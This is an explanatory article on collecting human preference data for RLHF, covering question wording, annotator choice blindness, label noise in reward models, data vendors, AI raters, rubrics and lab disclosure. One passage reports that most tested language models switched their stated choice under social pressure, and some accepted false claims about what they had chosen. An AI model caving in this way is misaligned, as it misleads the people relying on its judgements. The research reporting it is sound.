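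Changing the question takes by far the least effort of these measures, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a further test, the researchers added tunnels that moved the car to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider both the reward collected and where the car ended up. Choices moved only slightly in that direction, possibly by chance. Instead they moved significantly towards regret, which the researchers had intended to encourage with a different question.

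These groups were small, with nine or ten people each in every experiment except the first. The significance tests treat hundreds of choices by these few people as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check, including 33 of the 60 people in the first question experiment. In the teaching experiment, they excluded one of the 11 people who had learned about regret, but nine of the 19 in each of the other groups. The lessons on regret may have helped people understand the game, or the check may have left groups that were no longer comparable. The researchers argue from their full results that a better understanding of the scoring does not fully explain the effects.

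For a single chatbot reply, the distinction between partial return and regret mostly disappears, because the reply counts as one decision. The distinction could matter for long conversations and for AI agents that take many steps. Suppose an annotator watches an agent delete a file without a backup, then sees that nobody needed the file. She might approve of the outcome or object to the decision, and the on-screen question could be worded to specify which she should judge.

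### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychology to test whether annotators who click the wrong reply notice the mistake when they have to explain their choice. In earlier experiments, researchers asked people which of two faces they preferred and then secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of the swaps, and many explained a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

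Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the selected reply on its own and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, it showed the rejected reply instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant picked a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the same participant praised the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

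The figure of 91% unnoticed swaps is easy to misread. Wu sorted the reasons people gave by which reply they described:

| What the person wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that the reply was the wrong one | 9.0% |
| Gave a reason that fitted their original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the swapped reply | 21.0% |
| Gave a vague reason that could fit either | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly defended the wrong reply. More than a third still described the original reply, so the people who gave them may have remembered their choice without reading the page closely, or noticed the swap without mentioning it. AI models sorted the reasons, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.

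The experiment shows that people are poor at noticing a wrong record of their choice, so a confirmation page showing only the chosen reply is a weak safeguard against slips. Because Wu planted every one of these errors, the experiment does not measure how often they occur in real data. An ordinary labelling program would have stored the first click, which was the person's real choice. Professional screens also often keep both replies in view, which should make a mistake easier to spot.

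Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, calmly telling each one that it had chosen the other reply. Nine of them almost always objected, as long as their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give only a choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Social pressure was more effective than false statements. Most of the models usually switched when Wu told them that the other reply was much better and asked them to reconsider.

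### Does the noise average out?

Whether these results matter for a reward model depends on the kind of error, because some errors could cancel out over the many thousands of comparisons it learns from.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer reply A when asked which reply is better, but only 60% do when asked which is more trustworthy. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the implied gap between the replies' scores falls by about half, from ln(70/30) = 0.85 to ln(60/40) = 0.41. If the laboratory cared about the first question, collecting more labels with the second would not correct the result. It would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure of 60%, from about 10 points with 100 labels to about 1 point with 10,000.

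Random mistakes could produce the same drop. If a quarter of all clicks landed on the wrong reply, the share for A would be

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

Random mistakes move the votes on each pair of replies closer to an even split, but they do not change which reply is ahead as long as fewer than half of the clicks are wrong. Changing the wording of the question can reverse some of the results, because it can favour one kind of reply over another.

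Small effects of wording matter most to a chatbot's behavior on questions where people are evenly divided. Under the assumptions used earlier for the joke about religion, a chatbot trained on either the 70% or the 60% figure would write reply A almost every time, so users would hardly notice the difference. But if new wording moved a reply from 52% of the votes to 45%, the chatbot would go from writing it 69% of the time to 12%.

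Wu's work includes a large test of random error. Wu took Anthropic's comparisons, reversed a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result:

| Labels reversed | Fall in the reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

(With half of the labels reversed, the data contain no information about preferences.)

A reward model can still put most pairs of replies in the same order as it would have otherwise, even when many of its training labels are randomly wrong. The errors had a larger effect on the gaps between scores. The average gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong in the smaller of Wu's two models, and when about 33% were wrong in the larger one. A laboratory that checks only accuracy could miss this, and Razin's group had shown that scores too close together can slow a chatbot's training.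 The model trained on meaningless labels tended to give longer replies higher scores.

Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. As the number of candidates grew, every model gave its chosen replies higher scores. But when a reward model trained on the original labels scored the same choices, those of the model trained on meaningless data were no better than random picks. No people judged the replies in this test, so the results reflect any faults in Anthropic's original data.

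Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in close pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed which item it ranked higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when Wu reversed the same number at random. Wording and layout probably also affect close pairs most, so the errors they cause may do more harm than the same number of random errors.

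Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain when averaging fails to remove the effects of annotators' moods. If moods vary independently around a stable preference, their effects fade as the dataset grows. If working conditions push many annotators in the same direction for a long time, the effect survives, even when each person works alone. They suggest that people under lasting stress might start to reward emotional validation in a chatbot's replies, though this is a hypothesis and they have no data on it yet. The same reasoning applies to a screen that every annotator uses.

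Some evidence suggests that real annotators' inconsistency is systematic. Ghafouri and colleagues found that excluding inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that, in a dataset where 100 people rated requests from 0 to 100 for harm, the less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Their inconsistency therefore made the requests look less harmful overall instead of cancelling out.

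One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100, and a similar request in different technical language 0. Across pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The scale could explain part of the 13-point difference. Someone who rates almost every request between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict annotators will tend to look more reliable than lenient ones. Excluding inconsistent annotators would then remove lenient people along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that politics, personality and demographic traits explained little of the inconsistency, and they leave open whether excluding people would produce a better reward model.

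### Which results reach a trained language model

Engineers can try to correct systematic errors during training instead of preventing them on the screen. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, did this by adjusting β, the measure of how closely people's answers follow their real preferences. Engineers usually give every comparison the same β. Horter's group had a language model estimate the probability that each choice resulted from a cognitive bias, and then set

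β = logistic(k × (threshold − probability of bias))

where k controls how sharply β falls. With k at 10 and the threshold at 0.5, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95 and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05, so the second has very little influence on the reward model.

The researchers used questions with known answers, such as whether Linda, a politically active woman, is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The first must be at least as likely, but most people choose the second. They made the biased answer win three-quarters of the comparisons and trained a language model on the data. With the correction, the model favored the unbiased answer more often and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

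This experiment did train a language model, but the researchers generated the biased choices themselves instead of collecting them from annotators. Their method also needed information from outside the preference data. The model used to detect bias sometimes got the direction of the bias wrong, and the researchers corrected it with 20 labelled examples of each type of bias. A laboratory using a new screen or question would not have such examples unless it had first run an experiment to find out which way people's answers moved.

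The other experiments stop earlier or train something simpler:

| Study | Where the labels came from | What the researchers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Kern and colleagues | People using five screens | Classifiers for tweets |
| Reiter and colleagues | AI models using 12 designs | Nothing |
| Bansal and colleagues | GPT-3.5 using two formats | Reward models that picked from a chatbot's replies |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | People with different displays, lessons and questions | Reward functions for a small driving game |
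| Wu | Existing labels, some of them reversed | Reward models that picked from a chatbot's replies |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Existing ratings, with some people excluded | Nothing |
| Horter and colleagues | Simulated choices | Reward models and a language model |

None of the studies in the table collected people's preferences with two versions of a question or display and then trained a chatbot on each. Apple's study of designers comes closest, but it changed the kind of answer as well as the screen. Anyone who tries this experiment will also have to decide how people should judge the two chatbots. Bansal's results suggest using both formats for the final test too, since its format can affect which chatbot appears better.

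## Data vendors, AI raters and what laboratories disclose

Comparing two annotation interfaces requires control over both, which a laboratory that buys its preference data may not have. Data vendors such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor recruit and manage annotators and deliver their answers. Some also supply the interface. Surge builds its own labelling software, while the freelancing site Upwork finds people and the buyer has to build the rest. OpenAI, however, used Surge mainly to find contractors for WebGPT, its model that searched the web, and built the interfaces itself.

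### Instructions, batches and discarded data

Lambert, describing the purchase from the buyer's side, writes that vendors have more customers than they can serve, so they favour those with large budgets and famous names, and a new customer may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to get a training team to keep buying. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

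Buyer and vendor then agree on the instructions, long documents full of corner cases and priorities. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* offer clients a text to adapt. They open by telling annotators that the client wants to know "which type of responses people prefer to see from the model, and why", then say that meeting people's expectations means giving helpful, accurate and safe responses. An annotator who likes a funny but slightly unsafe reply could reasonably wonder whether to report her own taste or apply the client's standard.

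Annotators may get little help from their training. The slides of *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a course for survey researchers, list it as common practice to give annotators their instructions as a PDF and have them start producing data immediately, with no feedback and no chance to ask questions. Quality checks come afterwards. The slides give no figures for how common this is. By contrast, OpenAI's summarization project in 2020 gave annotators paid training and a shared chat room.

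The data arrive in weekly batches. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches for poor quality, since the first weeks serve partly to calibrate the work, and hope the data will improve their model by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert stresses that the replies should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because comparisons of other models' replies are less useful. The buyer therefore has to keep a model running for the vendor's annotators. If that model turns out badly, the contract continues and the annotators go on comparing replies that the buyer no longer trusts. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that were never used in a finished model.

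The calibration weeks would be the least wasteful time to test an interface, because the buyer already expects to discard much of the first batch. The buyer could assign half of the annotators to a second version of the screen and learn whether the labels differ. Lambert describes no such trial, which fits his view of interface design as more art than science. As an example of a subtle effect, he notes that users want fast answers but, now that they are used to models that reason before replying, can take a very fast reply as a sign of a less intelligent model. The delay before a reply is thus part of the interface too, and a vendor's engineers could change it without meaning to.

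### What alignment researchers wanted in 2022

In 2022, two recent graduates considered founding an organisation to supply human data to AI alignment researchers. They interviewed about 15 of these researchers, most of whom needed such data for their work. To avoid polite encouragement, they tried to ask for facts about the researchers' projects instead of opinions about the idea.

They dropped the plan. No laboratory described human data as a bottleneck it would go to great lengths to remove. People who had used Surge were mostly satisfied, and many companies had their own data teams or were building them.

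Collecting data took a lot of researchers' time. One person at OpenAI estimated that the WebGPT team had spent about 60% of its effort on it. A researcher elsewhere had recently spent a month on tasks such as writing test items, screening annotators and adjusting instructions. Another said that explaining an idea reliably to outsiders was often more work than carrying it out. Redwood Research, a non-profit that had hired Surge's workers to write prompts and judge whether a passage described an injury, found the process somewhat painful but attributed this mostly to working with people, who are slower and messier than code.

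The interviews also show that junior machine-learning staff often built the screens. They could put together a website, but they used whatever software they knew, and the next person might not know it. One researcher said a freelance programmer would be useful only if the same person stayed for a year or two.

Another researcher's team would have preferred ratings, for example from 1 to 10, but often used comparisons because it did not trust its annotators to rate reliably. Other researchers have studied the choice between ratings and comparisons as a question about measurement, but this team's choice depended on whom it could hire. The same researcher was willing to pay about three times as much for much better feedback, but had not yet tried Surge.

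Many of the researchers said they needed better data more than they needed more data, especially for subtle judgements such as how true a statement is or how well a study is designed. When the two graduates published their conclusions, a reader suggested a different gap in the market, which a new organisation could fill by hiring the existing vendors' annotators and building reusable software for feedback during training, or new interfaces that help people supervise a model.

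These interviews are better evidence about the demand for another supplier than about the value of a better interface, because researchers who have never seen two interfaces compared have little reason to ask for an improved one. Some had also stopped asking for data they could not afford. One team had given up on collecting feedback about code quality because software engineers' time was too expensive.

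### From annotators to written principles

Another way to deal with the cost of annotators is to use fewer of them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI did this for judgements about harm, in two stages:

1. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle and rewrites it. The engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The trained model writes two replies to each request. Another model reads a principle and both replies, and says which reply fits the principle better. Its answers, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, train the reward model.

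The second stage still has an interface, though no person looks at it. The researchers wrote the question as a multiple-choice item, drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, and recorded the probability the AI rater gave each option, not just its choice. When the rater reasoned before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. With this limit, the recorded preference is never stronger than the 60 to 40 split over the joke about religion. Designers of labelling screens make a similar decision when they choose how strong a preference an annotator can express.

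*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documents on six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Meta and Alibaba have acknowledged that models now generate most of their training data for alignment. Chalkidis also points to deliberative alignment, in which a company trains a model to reason about the company's written policies without having people write examples of that reasoning.

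When a program can check answers, as in mathematics, it can produce comparisons by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. An engineer can also create a pair by prompting a model with and without one of the request's conditions. In Lambert's example, the request is for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The engineer records the poem written with the letter condition as the better answer to the full request. It was also the better poem in this case, but the engineer would have recorded the same preference if it had been worse.

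Companies still employ people to make comparisons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the training data included text generated by other models, and that later training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. It also says it engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, lists information from users and from "human trainers and researchers" among the company's training data. Neither statement shows how much of the work people do, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. He adds that companies now also use people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

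### The interface for writing a rubric

People also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a request, usually with points for each criterion. An AI model checks a reply against the list, and the points add up to a score. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a medical test that appears in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 system cards, physicians wrote the criteria and a model applies them. Engineers can also use this kind of score as a reward in training.

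Suppose an expert writes a rubric for the question about getting red wine out of a wool carpet:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A (short) | Reply B (longer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to blot the stain, not rub it | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns against bleach | 4 | No | Yes |
| Uses no more than 100 words | 3 | Yes | No |
| Total | 12 | 8 (67%) | 9 (75%) |

Reply B wins. If the expert had given the warning 2 points instead of 4, reply A would have won with 8 points out of 10 against 7. The single author of a rubric decides how much the warning matters, whereas votes from several people comparing the same pair can reveal disagreement about it.

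AI raters remove some of the interface problems. They do not get tired or bored, and reading violent text all day does not upset them. A laboratory no longer has to worry about how quickly people can find the differences between two long replies. But changes in the wording and grouping of questions shift the labels of AI raters as well as those of people.

Writing a rubric is open-ended work, like the proofreading in Soylent, and it leaves the same room for minimal effort. A hurried expert may list criteria that are easy to state, such as length, and leave out tone. An expert who sees only the request may overlook faults that models commonly have, while one who sees two replies first may write criteria that describe little beyond the differences between them.

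If a model drafts the rubric and a person approves it, the main risk is overreliance, because a reviewer who sees a plausible list of criteria may not notice what is missing. Buçinca's remedy would be to have the reviewer write her own criteria before seeing the model's, but this would need testing on rubrics.

Careful design is also easier to justify for rubrics and principles than for individual comparisons. A mistake in a rubric affects the score of every reply to the request it covers, and a badly worded principle can affect thousands of requests, whereas an annotator's mistake spoils one comparison. There are also fewer items to work on, so spending ten extra minutes on each of 1,000 rubrics would add 167 hours, a third of what DxHF would add to 100,000 comparisons.

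### What outsiders can find out

D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards to trace how the company explained its design choices, focusing on how it selected annotators and what it told them.

RLHF is a form of content moderation that is harder to inspect than moderation on a social network. Users can notice and complain when their posts disappear, but nobody sees the replies that a model has learned not to write. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that OpenAI doesn't disclose enough for people with different values to evaluate its deployed systems properly. Polling has stricter disclosure standards. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, for example, expects pollsters to publish the exact wording of their questions and how they recruited respondents.

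Chalkidis's survey suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. It grades each release from 0 to 4 on ten questions, such as how the company designed the annotation task and how it hired and prepared annotators. Only the GPT, Claude and Llama projects provided high-quality information, and they did so in early papers, while later releases provided much less or none. Among the surveyed projects, only InstructGPT came with its full instructions for annotators, and only Anthropic's 2022 project released its preference data.

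The grades are one person's judgement, and the survey contains at least one misreading. Chalkidis says it is unclear how OpenAI collected preferences from its customers for InstructGPT, but the customers supplied the requests and contractors ranked the replies. The overall decline is still easy to confirm from recent system cards, the documents that companies publish with a new model.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a card of more than 300 pages for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Its section on crowd workers has two sentences. The first lists the same three tasks as the September card. In the second, the company says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and are committed to safe workplaces, and that its procurement contracts contain the detailed standards. The section omits the number of workers, their countries, their instructions and what they saw on screen.

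The September card repeats the two sentences almost word for word. They shorten a statement that, according to Chalkidis, Anthropic made about Claude 3 in 2024. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card that followed in November, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful changes in the card's summary of how Anthropic trained the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in about a page (pp. 6–7), while its chapter on how well others can monitor the model runs from page 43 to page 70. This is unsurprising, because system cards mainly report tests of the finished model. But a page or so leaves little room for instructions and screenshots, which took up many pages in the appendix of the InstructGPT paper.

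### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have a commercial reason to keep their methods from competitors. Chalkidis thinks other causes may matter more: developers have turned their attention to reasoning, images and agents, they rely more on AI feedback, and they may have nothing new to report about human feedback. Lambert adds that a vendor's standard contract often prohibits the buyer from releasing the data openly, so a laboratory that wanted to publish its data would have to negotiate permission before collecting them.

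A company that stays silent can also avoid questions about working conditions. Chalkidis worries that this silence hides the labour behind the models, and some of the researchers interviewed in 2022 complained that they could not see how much Surge's contractors earned.

The possible reasons for disclosing little about labelling interfaces have opposite implications for interface research. A company may keep its labelling screen secret to protect an advantage, in which case it presumably believes that the screen matters, or it may have nothing new to report and still show annotators two replies side by side, as Anthropic did in 2022. Either company could publish the same two sentences about crowd workers, so those sentences don't show which reason applies.

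Some evidence suggests that laboratories do more than they publish. In 2022 OpenAI was advertising several jobs on a human data team, and Anthropic was reportedly hiring one. Outsiders know of OpenAI's early trials of 1-to-10 ratings only from a brief passage, and of Google's redesigned summary screen only from a small pilot study. The 2026 system cards therefore don't establish that nobody tests annotation interfaces, but the known examples are old, small or unconnected with the training of a current chatbot, so they don't establish that anyone does.

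A company could easily remove much of this uncertainty by publishing its blank labelling screen and instructions without releasing any comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.
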